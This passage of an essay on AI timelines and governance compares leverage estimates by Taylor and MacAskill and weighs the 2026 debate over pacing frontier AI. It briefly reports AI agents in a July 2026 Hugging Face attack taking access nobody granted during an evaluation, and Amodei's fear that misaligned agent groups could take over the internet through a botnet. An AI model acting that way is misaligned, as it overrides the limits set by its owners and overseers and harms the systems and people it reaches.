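Taylor and MacAskill then separate two ways of improving the long-run future. Let P be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and V the value of the future if we avoid one. Ignoring any value the future has after a takeover, its expected value is P × V. Work on alignment mainly raises P, and its benefit is

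takeover impact = (rise in P) × V

Work on preventing coups or improving public debate mainly raises V, and its benefit is

trajectory impact = P × (rise in V)

The value of alignment work depends on V as well as P, because preventing a takeover does less good if the future is likely to go badly anyway, for example because a few people seize power. V may differ between the three dates, but people who argue that early arrival offers more leverage usually consider only the rise in P.

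Taylor and MacAskill each estimated V by guessing the chances of avoiding four other failures and multiplying those chances together. For each chance, they assumed that nobody had lost control to AI and that the failures in the rows above it hadn't happened.

| | 2027 (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2035 (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2045 (Taylor / MacAskill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
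| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people have good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Taylor's first row shows how she reached some of these figures. For 2027 she gives the United States an 85% chance of getting so far ahead that nobody could resist it, and China a 10% chance. She thinks a small group would take over in 22% of the American cases and 50% of the Chinese ones. The combined risk is 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%. By 2035 she expects the risk of an American coup to have fallen to 10%, because progress would be slower and people better prepared. But she also expects the chance that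 China gets decisively ahead to have risen to 30%, which cancels most of the improvement.

Taylor expects a much better future than MacAskill does. His figure for 2027 is nearly five times as high, mainly because MacAskill thinks very few people have values that would lead to a nearly ideal future. This gap doesn't affect the comparison between dates, which depends only on the ratio between each person's own figures. For 2035 against 2027, Taylor's ratio is 0.27 ÷ 0.21, or 1.29, and MacAskill's is 0.068 ÷ 0.044, or about 1.54. So someone working to prevent a takeover has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce the risk by at least 29% more there than in the 2035 scenario, using Taylor's figures, or 54% more, using MacAskill's. If they could reduce it by 1 percentage point in 2035, they would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027.

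The 2035 scenario is worth 58% more than the 2045 scenario on MacAskill's figures and 93% more on Taylor's. But Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which would reduce her 93% to about 75% without changing the order of the three dates.

Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well exceed the threshold, so they should focus on scenarios where AI arrives early. Researchers who already understand the problem are very scarce if AI arrives in 2027, because there is no time to train more. Money is less scarce, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Funders therefore probably have more leverage if AI arrives around 2035. By then they could have built up organisations, and they might be able to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers. The effective altruism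 community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and if that continued, it would be two to six times its present size after eight years.

For trajectory impact, they tentatively favour the 2045 scenario. They think society is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare, which raises P and so makes any improvement in V count for more. They can't tell whether V would be easier to improve in that scenario. People would understand the problems better by 2045, but today's safety community has close contacts at the leading companies and would probably have much less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

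The advice applies to tasks as well as people. Teaching high school students about AI does little if AI arrives in 2027 but may do a lot if it arrives in 2045. The same goes for supporting candidates for state office, who need time to reach more powerful positions, and for building up AI safety research in China. By contrast, detailed plans that use only today's safety techniques are most valuable if AI arrives soon.

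A funder who aims at 2035 may still have reason to spend earlier. Taylor and MacAskill point out that postponing all the work for later dates has drawbacks, and students need to start now to be senior researchers in nine years. The choice of which scenario to prepare for also depends on each one's probability, not just its leverage. Suppose a researcher can reduce the risk by 2 points if AI arrives in 2027 and by 1 point if it arrives in 2035. On Taylor's figures, the researcher's work is worth 0.42 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. If she gives the first a 15% chance and the second 45%, multiplying each value by its probability gives about 0.06 and 0.12, so she should prepare for 2035 despite having more leverage in 2027.

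Taylor and MacAskill call many of the inputs "illegible guesses". They first expected the future to look better if AI arrived later, but changed their minds after considering how much more powerful China might be by then. They also say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first. They put more weight on the general lesson that V belongs in the calculation than on the figures. The figures still show how strongly the result depends on a judgement about Chinese power, which many people who argue over timelines never mention.

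### The reply that early arrival has more leverage

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who read Ord's essay, gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years and a 25% chance that it would do so within two and a half. He agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should focus on early arrival.

He has other reasons besides how few people are working on the problem now. If AI arrives soon, less will have changed by then, so it is easier to design measures that fit the situation. People also tend to think more clearly about a concrete problem than a distant one. Finally, he expects AI to be more dangerous if it arrives early, and he thinks this gives most kinds of work more leverage.

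The last reason could be enough to meet Taylor and MacAskill's threshold. Suppose a project removes a tenth of the takeover risk, however large that risk is, and the risk is 40% if AI arrives in 2027 and 20% if it arrives in 2035. The project then removes 4 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second, a difference of 100%, which is well above the 29% to 54% required. But if the risk in 2027 is high because there is too little time for anything to work, the project might remove a much smaller share of it. The disagreement is partly about whether people can still reduce the risk during a short, dangerous period.

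Greenblatt also thinks work aimed at early arrival remains fairly useful if AI comes late, while the reverse is less often true. Researchers who develop a technique for monitoring today's AI agents will probably learn something about monitoring later ones, but a ten-year plan to build a field is nearly worthless if AI arrives in two years. This argument is good for technical research but weaker for politics, because a campaign that wins over one administration may offend the next.

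His advice is closer to that of Forethought's note than it first appears. It is mainly about people's labour, and the note also advises experienced people working against a takeover to concentrate on scenarios where AI arrives early. He is most sympathetic to the objection that much of the work should go towards improving futures without a takeover, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. This is the note's argument about trajectory impact, and he doesn't accept either half of it, but says he is very uncertain. He has also written that too little money goes to recruiting and training people who care about the long-run future. So even someone who expects AI soon, and thinks work has the most leverage if AI arrives early, can believe that more of today's money should go to building capacity.

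In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord agreed that preparing for early arrival has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but he wanted a balance between approaches suited to different dates.

### 80,000 Hours and its change of direction

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go well (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It would keep its older articles online and keep listing some other jobs, but do little or no new research into careers unrelated to AI. It accepted that those areas would become more neglected as a result.

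According to *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, nine years before the shift. During those years it also covered pandemics, nuclear war, animal welfare and other causes. The ranking alone had not led it to concentrate on AI, so something else must explain the change.

The announcement gives three main reasons. Staff at 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They believed there was a "window of opportunity" to influence AGI before governments and companies settled its laws and norms. And they thought the organisation was well placed to help more people use that window. The first reason is about how near the transition is, the second is about options that will disappear, and the third depends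 on the second. All three support the pivotal-present claim. The organisation also mentions the size of the risks and how little work people have done to reduce them, but their size already explained the ranking.

The first reason is worded cautiously, since "plausible" doesn't mean "likely", but a modest chance of AGI by 2030 could justify the change if early work has enough leverage. The announcement gives much less support for the second reason. Laws and norms are easier to influence before they exist, but legislators can amend laws later, and people who know more about AI might write better ones. The organisation also has to move people into new jobs before it has any effect, and MacAskill's broad definition would count that work partly as investment. A career change that takes two years can still be useful by 2030, but it would have been a poor response to a forecast of AGI in 2026.

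80,000 Hours said it would look for signs that the plan was going wrong, such as new information about AI's likely course. Because short timelines had prompted the change, one reader, untanglerfish, suggested that the organisation publicly commit to returning to a broader range of causes if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if AI failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. If either happened, AI could still rank first, as it has since 2016, but 80,000 Hours would have lost its main reason for neglecting the causes ranked below it.

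## What each claim implies for recommendations on governance

80,000 Hours can return to a wider range of causes if AI develops more slowly than its staff expect. A parliament that has ratified a treaty or set up an agency will find it much harder to change course, and its mistakes also affect people who never believed the forecast. Before recommending a measure to a government, we should therefore work out what someone has to believe about AI for the measure to make sense.

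### Three kinds of recommendation

The importance claim alone is enough to justify some measures, which we can call groundwork. A government can hire people who understand AI, require companies to report serious incidents, keep in regular contact with developers, and write rules that officials can easily revise. These measures are fairly cheap, and they help whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2070.

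Lasting rules, such as treaties, licences for developing powerful models, and permanent powers for new agencies, are hard to set up and remove, so officials usually have good reason to wait until they know more. That reason disappears if waiting would let someone else settle the matter, for example if companies or rival countries were about to establish practices that later governments couldn't change. The case for a lasting rule therefore depends on the belief that a choice made soon will be hard to undo, not on when transformative AI will arrive. A treaty on autonomous weapons might be urgent even if AI didn't transform the economy until 2080.

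Pauses, agreed limits on the speed of development, and emergency powers to halt a project make sense only if the AI transition is near. If it were fifty years away, researchers would spend a two-year pause studying systems quite unlike the ones that will matter, and patients would wait two years longer for new treatments.

| | What one has to believe | Main cost if the belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|
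| Groundwork | AI will have very large effects at some point | Some wasted salaries and paperwork |
| Lasting rules | A choice made soon will be hard to undo | A bad rule that stays in force for decades |
| Limits on pace | The transition is near, and people can use the extra time well | Delayed benefits, and less trust in the next warning |

The details of a measure can change which row it belongs in. An office that collects incident reports is groundwork. If parliament gives that office a permanent power to refuse licences, that power is a lasting rule, and if the office can order a company to stop training a model, it can also limit the pace of AI development.

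Many people who think AI is important also recommend general reform of institutions, such as a faster civil service, stronger courts or a better-funded free press. These reforms don't require any particular view of AI, but they take effect slowly. On Ord's forecast, a reform that takes ten years to change how a government behaves has slightly more than an even chance of being in time for the transition, and on Kokotajlo's it has about a one in four chance. Citizens may want such a reform for other reasons, but anyone who recommends it mainly as preparation for AI is relying on AI arriving late.

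### Garfinkel's answer in 2018

After his talk, someone asked Garfinkel whether governments should adopt any policies in response to AI safety concerns. He thought more expertise in government and more dialogue between the public and private sectors would be very valuable. But he hesitated to recommend concrete rules, partly because he didn't know which ones would help, and partly because he thought most AI decisions then facing governments weren't very critical. He had also said in the talk that truly irreversible decisions were unlikely to come soon.

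His hesitation didn't depend on advanced AI being far away. When asked about well-known sceptics, he mentioned Andrew Ng's comparison of worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said he didn't find such arguments compelling because nobody can be confident about timelines. So the shorter forecasts of recent years aren't enough to resolve his doubts. Even if a government knew that transformative AI would arrive in 2030, it would still need to know what to require of companies.

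His view that governments weren't facing critical decisions no longer holds. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls. It also reports that OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 more slowly and limit who could use which version, because officials thought it had abilities like those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

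We now know more than Garfinkel did in 2018 about which rules would help, but gaps remain. No model could break into computer networks then, so nobody could design a good test for that ability. Regulators can now require such tests and look at the results. Governments know much less about how to check that a rival country is keeping a treaty on AI, or what a ban on some future kind of system should cover. Garfinkel has been right so far about irreversible decisions. No government or company has clearly made one in the past eight years, though we might not recognise it until much later.

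### Acting too early and acting too late

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem for legislators who wait for better knowledge, now called Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many firms, jobs and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

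In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei mentions the dilemma when explaining why Anthropic asked for so little regulation at first. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but didn't know what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. He adds that Anthropic had the same trouble with its own safety policy. A company that writes a fixed list of requirements for future models, he says, may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A legislature can't amend a law as easily as a company can rewrite its own policy.

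Early rules can also lock in the wrong categories. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of laws that class whole fields, such as hiring or insurance, as high-risk. Software that reads scanned forms then falls under the same rules as software that decides who gets the job. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think early rules can help. After the US Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

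Acting late also has drawbacks. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work. Companies and their investors also have more to lose from regulation as the industry grows. President Trump, for instance, resists anything that could hold the industry back, partly because he thinks it helps drive the American stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

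An invented example can illustrate the risks of legislating too early and too late. Suppose a well-aimed law does 100 units of good and a badly aimed one does 20 units of harm. If parliament legislates today, its law has a 50% chance of being well aimed. If it waits three years, the chance rises to 80%, but by then it may be too late for any law to help. It could also pass a law today and review it in three years. A badly aimed law would then do only 5 units of harm before parliament replaced it with a new one, which would have the same 80% chance of being well aimed.

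| Choice | Expected good if the chance of being too late is 20% | If it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a law now that is hard to change | 40 | 40 |
| Wait three years | 61 | 30 |
| Pass a law now and replace it if it is badly aimed | 78 | 63 |

Unless the chance of being too late is above about 47%, waiting is better than passing a law that is hard to change. A law that parliament can replace does best in both columns, because it gives some protection now and parliament can still use what it learns. But legislators can't always choose this option. Lobbyists can weaken a law at its first review, and no one will give up an advantage for a treaty that either side can rewrite every three years. In 1946, for example, neither the Americans nor the Soviets would have disarmed on such terms.

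The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, with duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 it postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Supporters of the delay wanted time to finish the technical standards that companies would have to follow. They were assuming that later rules could correct almost anything that happened in the meantime. That is plausible for software that sorts job applications, though applicants it treats unfairly will wait longer for protection. The delay matters less for the dangers that worry people who expect the transition soon, because those come mainly from general-purpose models. Just Security points out that the Act places separate binding obligations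 on their providers.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest case that AI is important but the present isn't pivotal. Thompson (2026) notes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they compared AI to electricity, the car and the internet, and did not claim it was boring or unimportant. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on their essay, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "Over decades".

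"AI as Normal Technology" predicts slow change because organisations take a long time to adopt a new technology and rearrange their work around it. It also argues that this slowness protects us. Before a firm lets an AI system make important decisions, the system has to prove reliable in less important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

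Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of catastrophic misalignment "speculative", by which they mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, because we can't find out today whether leaders will start one in ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put more money into research on AI's risks before restricting anyone. This is sensible as long as the answer comes in time. If it had taken eight years to build a spacecraft that could deflect YR4, engineers would have had to start before the astronomers finished measuring.

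Government measures against one AI danger can increase another. If AI might escape human control, a government will want only a few closely watched companies to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term nonproliferation for such policies, which include licences, export controls and bans on publishing model weights. They worry more about people using AI against one another and about a few companies growing too powerful, and nonproliferation makes those companies more powerful. They also think it would fail, because many organisations already know how to build capable models, and governments would need ever harsher controls to stop them as training becomes cheaper. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw also exposes all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

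Narayanan and Kapoor don't think officials can resolve this by estimating probabilities, since there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe. They recommend policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They call the general approach resilience, meaning that society prepares in advance to limit the damage from shocks it can't predict. They sort such policies into four groups:

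- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research on AI's risks, transparency requirements and technical experts in government;
- measures against harm that help whatever happens, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI and control over it more widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

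Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. These overlap heavily with groundwork and general reform, so people who expect superintelligence in five years and people who never expect it can support many of the same bills. The fourth group doesn't meet the same standard. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. But changing course wouldn't withdraw models that people have already downloaded. Since they prefer policies that do no harm if their view is wrong, they have a reason to favor holding back the most powerful open releases. They could answer that concentrating AI in a few companies might be just as hard to reverse. If so, officials have to judge which danger is greater, which requires the kind of estimate the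 essay tries to avoid.

They also object to restrictions as illegitimate, arguing that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong objection to a ban that depends on one forecast. It is weaker against a rule that protects third parties, since people who fear an AI accident haven't agreed to bear the risk.

In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer readers who took "normal" to mean predictable or trivial. They expect effects that nobody can foresee, and say that institutions will have to react nimbly because they can't prevent every harm. They also say they should have made clear that resilience is important for dealing with diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. They hold the importance claim quite firmly, but reject the belief that the next few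 years will settle the outcome.

Some critics of *AI as Normal Technology* reply to a different claim. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that the paper is probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly the labour market will change by 2035. She thinks the real question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any other technology, and she answers yes. She may be right, but this is a stronger version of the claim that AI is important, and a government could accept it and still follow the paper's advice.

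The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakens the argument that an AI system must behave well before it can do harm. The agents that broke in had not earned trust in a series of less important jobs. They took access that nobody had given them, during an evaluation, so gradual adoption offered no protection. The attack did little lasting damage, which fits the view that society can absorb such shocks and learn from them.

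The case of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model gives each side some support. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy page published alongside Amodei's essay, the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic limited access to the model, a form of nonproliferation by a private company, which gave defenders time to repair the flaws. Unauthorised users then reportedly gained access, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor would have warned about. Just Security concluded that governments shouldn't have to rely on a company's goodwill in such cases.

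### Anthropic's eighteen months

Claims that a window is about to close seldom come with a date, so we can rarely check them. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, is an exception. It urged governments to "urgently take action on AI policy in the next eighteen months", a period that ran to the end of April 2026, and added that the "window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast."

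The company pointed to how quickly models were improving. The best score on a test of real programming problems had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year. In 2023 it had also warned that AI might pose real risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons within two to three years, and now thought those risks were substantially closer.

Although Anthropic considered the matter urgent, it mostly asked for groundwork. It wanted companies to publish their safety policies and the results of risk tests on each new generation of models, and it wanted outsiders to have some way to verify them. It wanted governments to encourage stronger policies through simple, flexible rules. In the United States, it preferred a federal law but feared that Congress would be too slow, so it suggested state laws as a fallback.

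By the end of April 2026, Congress had not passed such a law. California had enacted SB 53 and New York had enacted the RAISE Act, both of which require companies to disclose safety information, although New York's law takes effect only in January 2027. Amodei also counts Illinois's SB 315, which he dates to early 2026, but the governor signed it in July, after the eighteen months had ended. In Europe, the AI Act was adopted before Anthropic's appeal, and its obligations on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The backstop therefore partly worked in a few places, but the company's first choice did not happen.

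Whether the window closed depends on what Anthropic meant by "the window". If it meant the period before AI posed serious risks, its estimate of the timing was good. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that "now the risks are clearly here", citing Mythos Preview as his main example, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed a month later. Governments had largely missed the chance to put binding rules in place before the first serious incidents. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of whether its warning came true, but the incidents involved several companies.

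If the window was the chance to pass useful laws, it has since widened. In the same essay, Amodei describes "a unique window of opportunity", because clear evidence of danger and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually willing to act. In one exit poll after the congressional elections of November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A donor who had saved a campaign fund since 2024 could have spent it when the public was far more receptive. But the early state laws gave legislators something to build on, and someone had to fund the campaigns for them.

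Anthropic now asks for much more than it did in 2024. It wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block a model that failed, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. This would be a lasting rule, and Amodei says it would have been difficult to target in 2024. If he is right, the eighteen months after October 2024 were a good time for transparency laws but a poor time for the stronger law he now considers necessary.

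### The dispute over pace in 2026

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the government to support an international effort to develop them. They also said that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they didn't call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the request, likewise describes it as preparation for later coordination.

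Someone who doubts that the transition is near could still sign such a letter. Suppose, with invented figures, that developing the tools sacrifices 1 unit of value and slowing down sacrifices 20, and that slowing down brings a benefit of 60 if transformative AI is about to arrive and nothing otherwise. Doing both today sacrifices 21, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of early arrival is above 35%. Developing the tools now but slowing down only if the danger becomes clear gains 40 in that case, before subtracting the 1 for the tools, so it is worthwhile if the chance is above 2.5%. This second result holds only if people recognise the danger in time. Neither calculation includes the risk that a government will use a power to halt AI projects for its own purposes, which is a reason to treat some of the tools as lasting rules.

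The employees turned to government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. They can each get 3 by making a binding agreement to slow down, but only if each can check that the other is keeping it.

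In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan starts with independent evaluators who work inside each company, with access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators.

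Amodei's argument for slowing down assumes that the transition is near and that extra time is more useful now than it used to be. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes that with today's models, even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The same reasoning could support waiting, since next year's models will resemble the dangerous ones even more closely. His argument for slowing down in 2026 rather than 2028 therefore depends on his estimate of 6 to 12 months, or one close to it.

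At the end of November, Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an outline for legislation. It includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If every wait postponed the next generation by its full length, a 90-day rule would add a year after about four generations, and a 14-day rule would add a year after about 26. Anthropic's own wait therefore falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, as we should expect from a company whose rivals haven't agreed to wait.

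Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Several critics think he asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls the standard Anthropic is setting "woefully inadequate" and doubts that careful engineering can make superintelligence acceptably safe. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law to ban superintelligence permanently, and more than 50,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a prohibition when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* came out in 2025. The case for a permanent ban doesn't depend on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, because if people could never control it, building it would be as reckless in 2070 as in 2030. Supporters of a ban do need to believe that the loss of control would be irreversible and that better methods won't prevent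 it. Amodei rejects the second claim because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and was preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A company in the lead has the most to gain from an agreement to slow down. Karpf's argument doesn't rely on any date for transformative AI. He thinks regulation shapes what companies find profitable, and that would be a reason to regulate even if AI turned out to matter no more than social media.

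Governments have been less willing to slow down than the companies. Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump, too, is claiming that the present is pivotal. If whoever leads when advanced AI arrives will stay ahead for good, the next few years matter enormously, and Trump concludes that America should hurry. He and Amodei disagree mainly about whether the more likely irreversible loss is losing to China or losing control of the technology. China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

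Trump's conclusion also assumes that America would lose its lead if it slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might not change much. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, though probably not eliminate it. This is one analysis with many uncertain inputs, but it shows that someone can share Trump's view of the stakes and still reject his policy.

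The accord that Trump signed in September with the heads of six technology companies is weaker than what either side of this argument recommends. AP describes it as voluntary and focused on steps such as internal and external audits, in keeping with the president's preference for "self-policing". Anyone who accepts the importance claim can welcome such audits as groundwork. But to think them sufficient, one has to believe either that the companies will restrain themselves under competition or that governments will have time to pass binding rules if they don't. The companies' talk of a race that no company can leave on its own is evidence against the first belief, and Amodei's forecast, if correct, rules out the second.

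In December 2026 Congress still had no agreed bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in September, and although Democrats will control Congress from January, Trump can veto what they pass. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a *New York Times* report, describes committees competing to lead. One bipartisan outline, the FRONTIER Act, would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. If such a bill takes two years to pass, the office could still be useful on most forecasts. A legal limit on the pace of AI development that took as long would come into force well after the 6 to 12 months that worried Amodei in September.

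## Why the two claims are often run together

In public debate, people seldom separate measures that depend on the AI transition being near from measures that would help whenever it comes. They say that AI is enormously important and that governments must act now, as if the second claim followed from the first. They do this for several reasons, most of which affect careful people too.

### Words and ratings that leave out the date

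The two claims are run together partly because of vocabulary. Parfit wrote that we live during the hinge of history and immediately added that "the world has never changed as fast" (quoted by MacAskill). Fast change means that a lot is happening, but "hinge" also implies that our choices will decide what comes afterwards. A reader who agrees about the speed may accept this second claim without noticing.

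The word "urgent" causes a similar problem. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?*, a guide to choosing a problem to work on, uses "most urgent" for problems "where an extra year of work will have the greatest impact". This definition compares problems rather than years. Malaria could be the most urgent problem in this sense in both 2026 and 2040, but most people would take "urgent" to mean that we need to act now.

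The usual method of rating problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability has no separate score for timing either. 80,000 Hours scores each factor, with two extra points for every tenfold difference, and adds the scores together. Suppose AI gets 14 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 4 for tractability, a total of 24. Someone who thinks a deadline is close might add two points to scale, and someone who thinks AI's effects will be ten times as large would do the same. Both would get 26, so nobody could tell from the total which of them wanted to spend money this year. 80,000 Hours admits that it has no general way to allow for the effort a problem will attract in future.

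In the online discussion *Urgency in the ITN framework* (importance, tractability and neglectedness), someone asked why the framework ignores urgency. They suggested that if two events could each wipe out humanity, the one that will probably come sooner should get more resources. The people who replied disagreed about where urgency belongs. One thought it might belong under importance, which is the clearest example of the confusion. Another put it under tractability, because campaigners could stop octopus farming more easily today than after five or ten years of growth. The third chose neglectedness, reasoning that other people will eventually work on a problem that can wait, but may not reach an urgent one in time.

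The neglectedness answer comes closest to the comparison a donor needs, since it includes both present and future effort. But it leaves out the fact that the octopus farms become harder to stop as the industry grows, however many campaigners there are. A simpler solution is to score the problem twice, once for money spent this year and once for money spent in 2040.

### Conclusions that outlast their reasons

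On the Bostrom-Yudkowsky account, a superintelligence may soon determine everything that happens afterwards, so the importance claim nearly implies the pivotal-present claim. Bostrom called the challenge of superintelligence "probably the last challenge we will ever face". People persuaded by this account adopt both beliefs together and don't need to distinguish them. They may keep both even if they later give up the account.

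Garfinkel called this kind of change "justification drift". It happens when a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons for being interested change. He compared it to a dashboard warning light. It doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but people should check whether they are looking for reasons to believe what they already want to believe.

Garfinkel gave himself as an example. He first became interested in AI because of the risk of existential accidents, but by 2018 he was giving relatively more weight to political instability. He had also met technical researchers who once worried about a single system making an enormous leap in ability. They still worried about existential accidents, but for reasons that didn't depend on such a leap. Garfinkel thought his own change of emphasis might have been sensible.

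Changing one's reasons for thinking AI important, even sensibly, can leave the case for acting soon incomplete. In the story of a sudden leap, people had a deadline because they had to act before the leap, and the result was permanent because nobody could resist the system afterwards. Political instability doesn't guarantee a deadline or a permanent result. Countries might compete over AI for a century, and might recover from a war. Someone who has changed their reasons as Garfinkel did still has reason to think AI is important, but needs a new argument for acting this decade. One test of the new reason is whether it would have convinced someone who had never believed the old one.

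Garfinkel also thought effective altruists might be slow to notice such gaps because AI was fun to talk about and interest in it had become part of their culture. Sceptical AI researchers also rarely wrote detailed replies, and nobody can find out within their lifetime whether they have improved the far future.

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill noticed a related pairing of longtermism with the view that this century is the most influential ever. His impression was that many longtermists he knew would give this view more than a 30% chance, although longtermism doesn't imply it. One explanation he suggested is that if people at most times could do nothing about the far future, longtermism might seem true only because our time is an exception.

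He rejected this reasoning, partly because even a 0.1% chance of living at the most influential time might justify working to prevent extinction. But people may still reason this way. Anyone who has built a career on influencing the far future would find it discouraging to learn that the best time to do so is centuries away.

### News of rapid progress

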